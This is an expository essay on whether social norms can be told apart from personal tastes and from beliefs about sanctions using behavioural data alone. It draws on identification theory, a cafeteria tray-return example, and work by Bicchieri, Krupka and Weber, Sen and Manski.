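# Can the norms behind behaviour be identified from behavioural data alone?

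## Norms, preferences, beliefs and what identification means

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour, such as how to queue, whether to tip and how to split a bill. Social scientists cite norms to explain why people do things that take money or effort, but often the only evidence is a record of what people did. That record usually fits other explanations too. People may have acted on a personal preference or on what they expected others to do. Whether we can distinguish these causes using behavioural data alone is a question of identification, the part of statistics and econometrics that studies what we could learn from data if we had an unlimited amount of it.

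Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, describe a very simple case of the problem. A visitor enters a cafeteria in a foreign country, with a tray-return station at the far end of the room and no sign on the walls. Suppose the visitor stays through lunch and sees 80% of diners take their trays to the station and 20% leave them on the table. The 80% may like a clean table, they may think that people there disapprove of anyone who leaves a tray, or they may be doing what everyone else seems to do.

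A preference, or taste, is a person's own ranking of actions or outcomes, regardless of what others expect. A belief is the probability a person assigns to a fact. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in the group do ("most people here return their trays"), and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one should do ("most people here think I should return mine"). Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, distinguish both from a personal normative belief, which is a person's own view of what one should do. For example, a diner can think the tray rule is silly and still be sure that the other diners take it seriously.

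A norm is a rule that members of a group recognise as governing what one should or should not do. Researchers disagree about what must be true for such a rule to exist, so what the visitor is looking for depends on which account one adopts.

### Rival accounts of a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the most detailed account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), which covers situations where people's interests partly clash and partly coincide. In the cafeteria, for example, each diner saves a walk by leaving the tray, but all of them would rather eat in a tidy room. The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, calls a rule a social norm in a population if enough members meet two conditions. They know that the rule exists and applies to the situation. They also prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them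 to do so. For some people, these expectations are enough. Others must also believe that breaking the rule may bring punishment or reproach.

The norm exists when enough people have this conditional preference. They follow it when they also believe that the conditions hold. So a norm of returning trays can exist in a cafeteria where nobody returns them because each diner believes the others no longer do.

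On Bicchieri's account, a diner who returns a tray because of a norm would no longer want to if they came to believe that the others leave their trays, or that nobody expects the tray back. Bicchieri contrasts this with brushing one's teeth, which people do whether or not they expect their neighbours to do it. Testing for a norm in this way requires a change in beliefs, and a count taken over one lunch may contain no such change.

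On this account, a norm consists of preferences and beliefs, so asking whether the diners follow a norm or a preference is a badly posed question. The visitor can sensibly ask whether the diners' preference depends on their expectations. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, use this point to criticise economic models that treat fairness as a fixed concern for other people's payoffs. They regard such "social preferences" as stable dispositions, whereas a norm works through preferences that vary with what the group does and expects.

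Bicchieri's comparison of four players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows how hard it is to see the difference in conduct. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The table recasts the game for two diners seated together, with returning the tray as cooperation. Its last two columns follow from the rankings.

| Motive | Outcomes from best to worst (own act / other's act) | If the other returns | If the other leaves |
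|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow self-interest | leave/return, return/return, leave/leave, return/leave | leaves | leaves |
| Pure altruism | return/leave, return/return, leave/leave, leave/return | returns | returns |
| Benevolence | return/return, leave/leave, return/leave, leave/return | returns | leaves |
| Norm-following | return/return, leave/leave, leave/return, return/leave | returns | leaves |

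The benevolent diner would rather tidy up alone than leave the other to do it, and the norm follower may prefer the reverse. Yet both types act alike whatever the other diner does. A diner controls only one tray, and so never chooses between those two outcomes. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) makes the general point that a choice shows only that the person likes the chosen action at least as much as the other feasible ones. It doesn't show how the person ranks the rest. Bicchieri suggests that the two types might behave differently in a large anonymous crowd. Benevolence tends to fade with social distance, so the benevolent diner should return fewer trays there, and the norm follower about as many as before.

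The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber put the norm outside the individual. For Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), a norm is a collective judgement that assigns each available action *a* a rating N(*a*) between −1 and +1, negative for inappropriate actions and positive for appropriate ones. They then write a person's utility, the number that sums up how much an action is worth to that person, as

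u(*a*) = V(π(*a*)) + γN(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the money the action brings, V is the value the person puts on that money, and γ is how much the person cares about acting appropriately. Here "norm or preference?" splits in two. N describes the group and γ describes the person, but choices depend only on the product. A mild norm among people who care a great deal and a strong norm among people who care little can produce the same behaviour. Krupka and Weber get round this by measuring N separately, from other people's ratings of the actions.

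Tan and Ong distinguish norms from desires by whether they are shared. Desires differ from person to person, while a norm constrains everyone in the same setting, so an observer can pool evidence from several people. Tan and Ong study how laypeople think about norms and offer no theory of what norms really are, but they set out three useful possibilities. A norm might affect behaviour alongside desires that it leaves unchanged, it might act only by changing what people want, or it might do both. If norms act only by changing what people want, every norm-driven act is also a wanted act, and the observer cannot treat norms and desires as competing explanations.

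Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms without reference to conduct. In their definition, quoted in Gaus's (2014) review of *Explaining Norms*, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold matching normative attitudes, such as disapproval of breaches, and a significant proportion know that this is so. Their example is a population whose members all judge that one should not urinate in public pools and know that the others agree, but do it anyway, each mistakenly believing that everyone else refrains. Brennan and his co-authors hold that this population has a norm, although a visitor who went by conduct would conclude that it has none.

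Gaus doubts that English usage should decide how we define a norm, and would keep Bicchieri's model if it predicts well, even if it misses odd cases like the pool. That seems like good advice on choosing a definition, but it does not solve the visitor's problem, because on Bicchieri's account too, a norm and the matching conduct can occur without each other.

### Norms about what people do and what they should do

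All four accounts concern what one *should* do. Researchers call such norms injunctive, and Krupka and Weber distinguish them from descriptive norms, which are the actions people regularly take. Researchers use these terms inconsistently, which can hide the identification problem. Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, uses "behavioural norm" to mean the most common behaviour once people have settled into a stable pattern. If the cafeteria is in such a state, the visitor's count is enough to show that returning trays is the norm. Bicchieri's "descriptive norm" is narrower. It is a practice that people follow because they expect others to follow it, not because they feel obliged to, such as driving on the same side of the road to avoid a crash. A count cannot establish that a practice is a norm in this sense, because that depends on why people conform.

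Some people have internalised a norm, meaning that they follow it even when nobody expects them to or can see them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the sociologist Talcott Parsons's version of this idea, in which people absorb norms from childhood until conforming becomes a need of their own and outside sanctions are no longer needed. A diner who has internalised a norm of returning trays will do so in an empty room, but so will a diner who just likes clean tables. On Bicchieri's account, the unconditional commitment is closer to a moral rule than to a social norm, but the visitor must still tell a moral rule from a taste.

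Which of these causes a behaviour affects how to change it. Bicchieri and colleagues list twelve explanations researchers have offered for child marriage, including the rising cost of a dowry for older girls, fear for a daughter's reputation, and tradition. Each can explain the same marriages. A programme has to change the incentives if dowry costs drive the practice. If a social norm drives it, parents will wait for the people whose opinion they care about to change, so the whole group has to change together.

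### From a count to a utility

To say exactly what the 80% leaves open, one needs a model that connects what people value with what they do. Economists commonly use the logit model. Each option has a utility plus a random part, which stands for everything the observer cannot see, such as a ringing phone or a sore foot. The person takes whichever option has the higher total. Under a standard assumption about the shape of the random part, the chance that a diner returns the tray is

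P(return) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_return − u_leave))

Solving for the utilities gives

ln[P(return) / P(leave)] = u_return − u_leave

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of the two choices. At 80% that ratio is four to one, and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. If diners were indifferent on average, half would return their trays and the log-odds would be zero. Only the difference between the utilities affects behaviour, and the spread of the random part sets the unit for that difference.

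Now divide the gap of 1.39 between a taste for returning trays, net of the bother of the walk, and the pull of a norm:

- Cafeteria A: taste 1.39, norm 0. Prediction: 80% return their trays.
- Cafeteria B: taste 0, norm 1.39. Prediction: 80% return their trays.

Counting 100 diners gives the 80% with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and counting a million reduces the margin to less than a tenth of a point. But the larger count brings the visitor no closer to knowing which cafeteria this is, because both would produce the same percentage. Manski compares this problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. However often observers saw this, they would need to know some optics to tell whether the image causes the movement, reflects it, or responds with it to something else.

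### What identification means

Manski separates two tasks that people often run together. Statistical inference deals with the error that comes from a limited sample. Identification deals with what one could conclude from an unlimited one. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, turns this into definitions. Let φ be everything one could learn from unlimited data of the kind at hand; in the cafeteria, φ is the figure of 80%. A model is a set of assumptions about how people behave and how the data came about. Then:

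- Two values of an unknown quantity θ are *observationally equivalent* if the same φ could arise from either.
- θ is *identified* if no two different values are observationally equivalent, so that φ and the model fix it uniquely.
- θ is *partially identified* if φ and the model rule out some values but leave more than one.

People also apply "observationally equivalent" to whole explanations that predict exactly the same data, as with cafeterias A and B. Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model. Even in a randomised experiment, the researcher must assume, for example, that participants do not influence one another.

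The count partially identifies the pair (taste, norm), since only pairs that add up to 1.39 fit it. But the norm's share alone is unidentified, because it can be any number, even a negative one, as long as the taste makes up the difference.

Assumptions can narrow the possibilities. If the visitor assumes that, apart from the norm, nobody enjoys carrying a tray across a room, the taste is zero or below and the norm's pull is at least 1.39. If the visitor assumes that neither the taste nor the norm pulls against returning the tray, the norm's pull is between 0 and 1.39. The two ranges share only the value 1.39, although the data are the same in both cases. Manski recommends starting with what can be inferred from the data alone and adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see which ones the conclusion depends on. Stronger assumptions make the inference less believable, which he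 calls the law of decreasing credibility.

### Behaviour that unfolds over time

A diner makes several decisions over a lunch, and models of sequential behaviour describe these decisions and their consequences with three objects. The *policy* describes how the diner acts in every situation, for example "returns the tray nine times in ten if there is no queue, and half the time if there is one". The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing its value to the diner. The *transition law* gives the probability that an action in one situation leads to each possible next situation. For example, leaving the tray might lead to a reproach one time in twenty and to an undisturbed exit otherwise.

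Unlimited observation of diners reveals the policy and the transition law, at least for the situations and actions that occur. These are the φ of the sequential problem. The reward function is unobserved. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods from computer science, infers it from actions, but this requires an assumption about the *planner*, the process that turns rewards into a policy. The logit model is one such assumption, applied to a single choice. Even a perfectly recovered reward function would not be enough to identify a norm, because a high value on returning the tray could reflect a taste, a norm or the wish to avoid a scolding.

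### What counts as behavioural data

"Behavioural data" can mean several things, and the prospects for identification depend heavily on which of them the observer has.

Choices observed in only one setting are the least informative behavioural data. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that observing a collective practice does not by itself show what sort of practice it is. Prohibitions are even harder to identify. Bicchieri points out that when a norm forbids something, there is usually nothing to see, and the absence of an act looks the same whether people avoid it because of a rule or have never wanted to do it.

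Choices across settings provide more information than choices in one setting. Suppose that in a second cafeteria, where the visitor is sure that no tray norm exists, 40% of diners return their trays. The log-odds there are about −0.41, and the difference between the two rooms, roughly 1.80, measures the norm's effect in the first. That holds only if the diners in both rooms have the same tastes and the same walk to return their trays. The assumption that some variable affects one cause of behaviour and not the others is called an *exclusion restriction*. Subtraction isolates the norm's effect only under this assumption, which the tray counts cannot confirm.

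Sanctions are a third kind of evidence. In Tan and Ong's story, a second diner leaves without returning the tray, and a third loudly tells the second off. The reproach shows that somebody cares about a tray that is not their own, which people returning their own trays would not show. It doesn't prove there is a norm, since the critic may just want a tidy room, and Tan and Ong's models therefore give the critic desires as well. The absence of reproach is even weaker evidence, because Bicchieri notes that a social norm may have no enforcement at all, and that people sometimes arrange their lives so that a norm never comes into play. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would later have to repay. An observer would have recorded no compliance, breach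 or reproach, though the norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night.

Researchers can also ask diners what they expect of one another. The answers cover beliefs that the other records leave out, but they are not behavioural data in the strict sense. Manski complains that economists long refused to use such subjective data and assumed what people expect when they could have measured it. The answers can be unreliable, because respondents may give the reply they think proper and have little reason to guess carefully what others approve of. Bicchieri and colleagues add that even honest answers may not show why a diner returns a tray. A diner may sincerely report liking clean tables, thinking it right to return trays, and believing that everyone else thinks so too. All three reports can be true even if only one of these reasons leads the diner to return the tray. To find out which,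 researchers have to change an expectation and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

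## Telling a norm from a taste in single choices

Krupka and Weber's formula for utility puts the visitor's problem in a form one can calculate with. In their version, V is the value of the money an action brings. Trays involve no money, so let V(*a*) stand for everything a diner likes or dislikes about an action apart from the norm, including the effort of the walk. Assume too that nobody expects a scolding, which would add a further term. Then

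u(*a*) = V(*a*) + γN(*a*)

where N(*a*) is still the group's rating, from −1 to +1, and γ the diner's weight on it. The log-odds for the 80% who return their trays then give the visitor one equation:

[V(return) − V(leave)] + γ[N(return) − N(leave)] = 1.39

One solution is that of cafeteria A, a taste of 1.39 and no norm. But carrying a tray across a room is a nuisance, so the visitor may find it more plausible that diners dislike the effort, with a taste of −0.61, and follow a norm of 2.0, which also gives a total of 1.39. If any norm disappeared, 80% of diners would still return their trays under the first solution, and about 35% under the second.

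Offering more actions doesn't help. Suppose the cafeteria puts a trolley halfway to the station, so that diners can leave the tray on the table, drop it at the trolley or carry it to the station. The shares of the three actions give two log-odds, but there are two unknown differences in taste and two in the norm. In general, *K* actions give *K* − 1 equations and twice as many unknowns. Subtracting any amount from an action's V and adding it to its γN leaves every predicted share unchanged.

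Even a visitor who somehow knew that the norm was worth 2.0 could not split that figure into γ and N. Diners might give the rating a weight of 1 in a group that rates returning at +1 and leaving at −1, or a weight of 10 in a group whose ratings of the two actions differ by only 0.2. Because the ratings cannot differ by more than 2, γ must be at least 1, but this bound comes only from the choice of scale. People's weights can still be compared. If the same norm is worth 2.0 to one diner and 1.0 to another, the first cares twice as much about it, whatever N is.

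Krupka and Weber point to a way to hold the taste constant, which is to compare two settings where the available actions bring the same money but the group rates them differently. If V depends only on money, it is the same in both settings, so any change in what people choose must come from N. This is an exclusion restriction like the one that let the visitor compare two cafeterias. To use it, an observer would need to change something that alters the group's rating of an action without changing the action itself. One candidate is the set of other actions on offer, which economists call the menu.

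### When the menu changes

If a person with a fixed ranking of options picks one from a large menu, they should still pick it after some of the others are removed, because it still ranks above those that remain. Economists call this contraction consistency. Leaving aside the random part of utility, the formula above satisfies it as long as the values V and N give each action don't depend on the menu.

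The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that such a condition cannot serve as a general test of rational choice, because nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of Sen's examples is a person who learned as a child "never pick the largest slice of cake". Suppose this person likes cake and values a large slice at 3, a medium one at 2 and a small one at 1, but breaking the norm by taking the largest slice on the table lowers its value to them by 5.

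| Slices on the table | Large | Medium | Small | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | 3 − 5 = −2 | 2 | 1 | medium |
| Medium, small | not available | 2 − 5 = −3 | 1 | small |

The person takes the medium slice when all three are available and the small slice when the large one is gone. No fixed ranking of the slices fits both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. The person's liking for cake stayed the same, but N changed because the medium slice became the largest.

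The same thing could happen with trays. A diner might want to save effort but follow the rule "never choose the least considerate option". When this diner can leave the tray on the table, put it on the trolley or take it to the station, they use the trolley. At a standing bar, which has no tables, the trolley is the least considerate option left, so they walk to the station. A visitor who saw both choices could rule out a fixed ranking of the three actions.

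But the ordinary tray norm, "Don't leave your tray on the table", forbids the same action in every menu, so a diner who obeys it uses the trolley in both rooms. So does a diner who has never heard of the rule but hates a messy table. The menu test only detects norms for which the alternatives affect whether they forbid an action, and many everyday norms forbid the same actions whatever the alternatives. Baigent (2007), in *Choice, norms and revealed preference*, reaches a similar but more general result about people who apply two ways of choosing in order of priority, at least one of which comes from a norm. In every such arrangement, the final choices may look just like those of someone pursuing a preference, though they need not. Baigent concludes that studying particular classes of norms is more fruitful than studying norms in general.

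### Which choices a norm allows

Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, state conditions on choices alone that hold exactly when a person follows the cake rule. Such a person takes the second-largest item if one item is larger than all the rest, and otherwise takes one of the largest.

Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, places a close relative of this rule in a two-stage model. The person first rejects the options that a norm makes unacceptable and then picks the best of what is left. Under what Xu calls a modesty-based norm, the person rejects only the top option. Xu proves that choices fit this norm, for some ranking of the options, if and only if they meet five conditions, which in terms of cake are:

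- The person takes nothing if there is only one slice.
- The person takes a slice whenever there are two or more.
- Among any three or more slices there is an untaken one that acts as a reference point. As long as it and the chosen slice stay on the table, removing other slices makes no difference.
- If the person takes a certain slice when it is paired with each of two others, they do not take it when all three are there.
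- If the person passes over a slice in a menu, and passes it over again when the only alternative is the slice they took, they never take it from a pair made with any other slice in that menu.

The fourth condition separates the modest eater from an ordinary one, who would take a favourite slice from both pairs and from all three, so the conditions do exclude some behaviour. But in this model the same ranking determines both what the person likes and what the norm forbids. This is why Xu can infer the ranking by reversing the choices from pairs, so that someone who takes the small slice and leaves the medium one must prefer the medium one. An observer who did not assume that one ranking determines both could just as well conclude that the person likes small slices.

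Different norms can also produce the same choices over a limited range of menus. Under Xu's median-based norm, a person takes the middle option, or the lower of the two middle options if the number is even. Xu links this norm to the Confucian teaching that one should strike a balance. A balanced eater, who follows this norm, takes the smaller of two slices and the middle one of three, as the modest eater does. With four slices, the modest eater takes the second-largest and the balanced eater the third-largest. They also differ when offered a single slice, which only the balanced eater accepts. An observer who sees only choices from two or three slices therefore cannot tell them apart.

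Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, find this approach too narrow. If a fruit basket holds one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples need not take the orange to be polite, because the other guests may all prefer oranges. Bossert and Suzumura therefore separate the norm from the ranking and describe it as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that one may not choose from it. Any such list will do, as long as every menu keeps at least one permitted option. A choice is then rational, given the norm, if the chosen option is permitted and at least as good as every other permitted option. Sen had moved in this direction in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), where a person first restricts the menu to permissible options and then looks for the best of them.

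In the standard theory, taking *x* when *y* was available shows that the person likes *x* at least as much as *y*. Bossert and Suzumura allow this inference only if the norm permitted *y*. In the cake example, choosing medium from all three slices shows that the person ranks medium above small, since the norm permitted both. Choosing small from the remaining two shows nothing about their preferences, because small was the only permitted slice. Restricting the inference removes the contradiction, but it also leaves no evidence of whether the person likes the large slice most or least, because the norm forbids it whenever another slice is available.

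Bossert and Suzumura then prove which choices are consistent with a given norm, assuming the person has a complete and transitive ranking. If the person's choices among permitted options show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one permitted option in a menu ranks at least as high as all the others, they must choose it from that menu, alone or together with others that are equally good. For example, suppose the norm is "never take the largest slice" and a person offered extra-large, large, medium and small slices takes the large one. If the small slice is no longer available, the norm still forbids only the extra-large slice, so the person must still choose the large one. If they switch to medium, the norm and such a ranking cannot together explain their choices.

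### When the norm is unknown

That test works because the observer already knows the norm. The visitor to the cafeteria doesn't, and Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, asks whether choices could reveal it. They almost never can. Whatever a person chooses, there is a possible norm that forbids every option they didn't choose. Under that norm, their behaviour is rational however they rank the options, because nothing else was allowed. So every possible pattern of choice fits at least one norm, and without some limit on what counts as a norm, the theory cannot classify any behaviour as irrational.

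Yamamori works out when this catch-all norm is the only one that fits. The condition is very demanding and fails, for example, whenever a person picks exactly one option from every menu and at least one menu offers a real choice, as in most records of behaviour.

In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. Sen's explanation is that the guest wants an apple but good manners forbid taking the last one. In Yamamori's alternative, the guest does not want an apple, takes one of the two to avoid being rude to the host, and uses the last apple as an excuse to decline while appearing considerate. Sen attributes taking an apple to taste and declining to a norm, and Yamamori does the reverse, yet both explanations predict the same two choices.

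Some restriction is therefore necessary. Yamamori suggests considering only norms that fit an ethical ranking of the options. Tutić (2015), in *Revealed norm obedience*, models a person who follows the norm in the situations it covers and their own preferences everywhere else. If the observer knows which situations the norm covers, the person's choices in other situations reveal their tastes. Like the earlier comparison with a cafeteria that has no tray norm, this approach assumes that tastes do not differ between the settings.

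Something other than a norm may also cause a reversal between menus. Bossert and Suzumura discuss Sen's story of a person who accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The new option changes what the guest believes about the host. The guest prefers tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with drugs, so one stable preference explains both decisions. Likewise, a new trolley in a cafeteria might lead diners to believe that the staff are overworked. Lahiri (2000), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Choosing The Second Best*, observes that altruism can have the same effect as politeness. A person may leave the best item because manners require it or because they want someone else to enjoy it.

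### Menu effects in choice shares

So far each person has made one definite choice from each menu, but the visitor sees percentages. The corresponding condition for percentages is Regularity, under which adding an option to a menu cannot increase the share of an option that was already there. Suppose that in another cafeteria 30% of diners return their trays and 70% leave them. The manager then puts out cloths so that diners can also return the tray and wipe the table. If every diner has a fixed ranking of the options, each one either does the same as before or switches to the new option, so the share who only return the tray cannot rise above 30%. If it rises to 35%, with 5% also wiping and 60% leaving their trays, no mixture of fixed tastes can explain the change.

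Hashidate and Yoshihara (2023), in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, build a theory of such violations for the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a passive recipient. In the model, the divider cares about money and chooses at random, with probabilities they control. The menu matters only through its most generous option, called the normative ceiling. A higher ceiling makes the probabilities less responsive to money, and therefore more even across the options.

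They work through an example with $10. When the person can either keep everything or split the money equally, the model gives probabilities of 71.5% and 28.5%. When the person can also give everything away, the model gives that option a probability of 19.5%. The probability of keeping everything falls to 48.3%, but the probability of the equal split, which is now a compromise between two extremes, rises to 32.2%.

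The model also predicts when adding an option should not make an existing one more likely. If the menu already includes giving everything away, adding one of the other two options does not change the ceiling, and the probability of every existing option must fall. An addition can never make the most selfish option more likely. This last prediction distinguishes the model from a rival explanation, that people randomise to give the recipient a fair chance, because under that motive an addition can make the most selfish option more likely.

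Hashidate and Yoshihara cite an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu (2025), in which 104 people assigned probabilities to the options in these same menus. The choices of 42% violated Regularity. Logit and every other model in which people have fixed, if varied, tastes therefore fail for those participants. The 42% includes violations of any kind, so it does not by itself confirm the normative ceiling.

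The theory also recovers only limited information about the norm. The choices determine how the norm *ranks* the options but not by how much it favours one over another. Even the ranking can be recovered only because Hashidate and Yoshihara assume that taste is selfish, so that more money for oneself is always better. This assumption rules out a person who simply enjoys giving. It also means that the most selfish option must always be the most likely choice, so the model could not describe a diner who dislikes the walk but still returns the tray 80% of the time. The standard it recovers is also personal, and may be only one diner's private idea of good behaviour.

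### Redescribing the options

A more basic objection is that the reversals are an illusion produced by careless description. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that examples like Sen's leave out features of the options that are crucial to the choice. For the cake eater, "the medium slice while a larger one remains" and "the medium slice when it is the largest" are different things to choose. Once one lists them separately, a single fixed ranking explains everything:

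1. medium while a larger slice remains
2. small while a larger slice remains
3. medium when it is the largest
4. large when it is the largest

When there are three slices, the person can have the first item on the list and takes it. When there are only two, the first item is unavailable, so they take the second. These choices satisfy contraction consistency, and what looked like a norm is now a taste for slices that are not the largest.

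The objection is correct about identification. "Reject the largest slice, then take the one you like best" and "rank the largest slice last and the others by how much you like them" lead to the same choice from any menu of two or more slices, so they are observationally equivalent.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because unlimited redescription could explain any behaviour. If an option's description can include every detail of the menu, a medium slice chosen from three is a different option from a medium slice chosen from two. No two menus then share an option, so any possible set of choices fits some ranking. This is Yamamori's problem, with tastes in place of norms. To make a prediction, the objector has to say which details count. If the only one is whether a slice is the largest, the taste theory again rules out taking the large slice from four and then switching to the medium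 one when the small one is removed. Bossert and Suzumura's theory rules out the same switch once the observer has specified the norm.

The objector also seems unable to choose the relevant details from the choices alone. The additions "while a larger one remains" and "while an odd number of slices remains" fit the two cake choices equally well, but only the first seems sensible, because we know that people learn not to grab the biggest piece. Preferring it means relying on knowledge of values and norms, as Sen said one had to.

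Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, develop a theory that puts some limits on redescription. In their theory, a person attends to only some properties of the options and chooses the option whose properties they most prefer. These properties may include a relation to the context, such as whether an option conforms to a norm that applies there, so a norm can count as a reason without making every menu unique. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that choices can show which properties a person attends to. If someone chooses coffee over peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a theory that they care only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice.

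With cups, the observer can easily fix this by serving the coffee in a blue one. The same approach sometimes works for norms. Taking a modest slice of cake also leaves more for others, but if the person is served last, taking the largest slice deprives nobody. Someone following a rule against taking the largest slice should still refuse it, while someone who only wanted to leave more for others should take it. This test distinguishes between two reasons the observer has already thought of, but it can't rule out a third.

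Redescribing the options also leaves open the visitor's main question, whether a diner's preference depends on what they expect of others. A diner who simply likes modest slices will still prefer them in a company where everyone grabs the largest, but Bicchieri's norm follower will not. To cover both diners, the objector would have to write the company's expectations into the options as well. *Norms and Emotions* (Saruya and Yagasaki, 2025) makes a similar move explicitly. In its model, people compare their own conduct with a reference point, which depends on what they believe others admire and what they believe is common, and they feel pride or shame at the difference. A change of menu may alter those beliefs without the observer noticing, as the offer of cocaine did.

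## Telling a norm from beliefs about what others will do

The calculations so far assumed that no diner expects a scolding. Without that assumption, fear of other people's reactions can produce the same record as a norm. Suppose the walk to the station again lowers the log-odds of returning a tray by 0.61, and diners give no weight to what the group thinks appropriate but believe that anyone who leaves a tray has a 20% chance of being scolded. If a scolding would lower their utility by 10 on the same scale, leaving a tray has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. The log-odds of returning it are then −0.61 + 2.0 = 1.39, and 80% of diners return their trays. The rate would also be 80% if diners expected no scolding but had a norm that added 2.0 to the log-odds.

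Many other combinations also give 2.0, such as a 40% chance of a reproach that lowers utility by 5 or a 5% chance of one that lowers it by 40. The cause matters once conditions change. If the manager puts up screens so that nobody can see who left which tray, diners who only feared a reproach return 35% of their trays, while those who follow the norm for its own sake still return 80%. If the room fills up and the chance of a reproach doubles to 40%, the diners who fear a reproach return 97%.

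Whether a diner who acts from fear of a scolding is following a norm depends on the account of norms. For Bicchieri, fear of punishment can be part of following a norm, while in Krupka and Weber's formula it would be a separate term. There may also be no norm, because one bad-tempered cleaner is enough to make diners expect a scolding.

### Fair offers and feared rejections

Experimental economists faced the same problem with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which many economists took as evidence that people commonly prefer fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) repeats his 2002 objection that a selfish proposer may also offer half, for fear that the responder will refuse a smaller share.

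In a simple ultimatum game with $10, the proposer can offer only $2 or $5 and is sure that the responder would accept $5. A selfish proposer keeps $5 by offering $5 and expects to keep $8*p* by offering $2, where *p* is the proposer's estimate of the chance that the responder accepts $2. Offering $5 is therefore better for a selfish proposer when *p* is below 0.625. A fair-minded proposer offers $5 whatever *p* is. An observer who sees an offer of $5 learns only that the proposer is fair-minded or thinks $2 is too likely to be rejected.

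Manski's own example allows any offer from nothing to the whole sum. It has two kinds of proposer. One wants as much money as possible, and the other cares equally about both players' payoffs, which Manski represents by multiplying the two payoffs together. Each may hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $10, their best offers are:

| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
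|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $5 | $6.67 |

In the top row, for instance, a selfish proposer who offers *c* dollars expects to earn (10 − *c*)(0.5 + *c*/10), which is highest when *c* is $2.50. Four of the six types offer exactly half. The other two offers seem to identify the proposer's type only because the list is so short. A selfish proposer who was convinced that responders refuse anything below two-thirds would also offer $6.67.

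Pessimistic beliefs can also hide a norm. Some of the 20% who leave their trays may accept the rule but not follow it because they expect others to leave theirs.

### Why more choices do not help

Both examples follow from the way expected utility combines beliefs and values. Let *s* stand for a possible state of the world, such as "someone nearby will object", *p*(*s*) for the probability a person gives it, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the value of action *a* in that state. The person compares actions by their expected utility,

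Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all the states. Now take any other belief *q* that gives a positive probability to each of the same states, and define new values *u\**(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*). In each state, *q* times *u\** equals *p* times *u*, so every action has the same expected utility as before. The two descriptions predict the same choices and are observationally equivalent.

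For the fearful diner, leaving the tray rather than returning it is worth 0.61 if nobody objects and 0.61 − 10 = −9.39 if somebody does. With a 20% chance of an objection, the average is −1.39. A second diner thinks the chance is 50% but is less sensitive, so the two outcomes are worth about 0.98 and −3.76. The average is again −1.39, so we could not distinguish the two diners by their choices, however many lunches we observed.

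An observer who knew either a person's beliefs or what each outcome was worth to them could learn something about the other from their choices. The usual theory of rational choice provides neither. Manski points out that the axioms Leonard Savage published in 1954, which economists often use to justify expected utility, place no restriction on the content of a person's beliefs. The observer has to get the missing information from a further assumption or from other data.

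### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists most often assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the actual probabilities of the events they face. The visitor could then infer what diners expect by counting reproaches. Suppose that one in five people who leave a tray at lunch gets told off, and nobody does in the evening. Suppose also that 80% of diners return their trays at lunch and 35% in the evening. If diners know the reproach rates and nothing else differs between the two meals, the log-odds of returning a tray fall by 2.0 because the chance of a reproach falls by 0.2, so the weight diners put on avoiding a reproach must be 10 on the log-odds scale.

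But suppose diners don't know that evenings are safer. They then return their trays equally often at both times, and a visitor who assumes their beliefs are correct concludes that they don't mind being told off. Manski found the same danger in research on education. Some economists who study why people go to college have assumed that students take their own ability into account when predicting their earnings, and others have assumed that they don't. If students ignore their ability, a researcher who assumes the opposite may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the financial return to college.

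Manski considers it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are generally even close to correct. Students who want to predict their earnings face the same problems of inference as labour economists, who have better data and still disagree. Diners are not obviously better at predicting what would happen if they left a tray. Someone who always returns their tray can learn whether people get reproached for leaving one only by watching others, and if the norm is so strong that nobody breaks it, there are no reproaches to see. Diners' beliefs could then stay badly wrong for years.

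### Assuming that the goal is known

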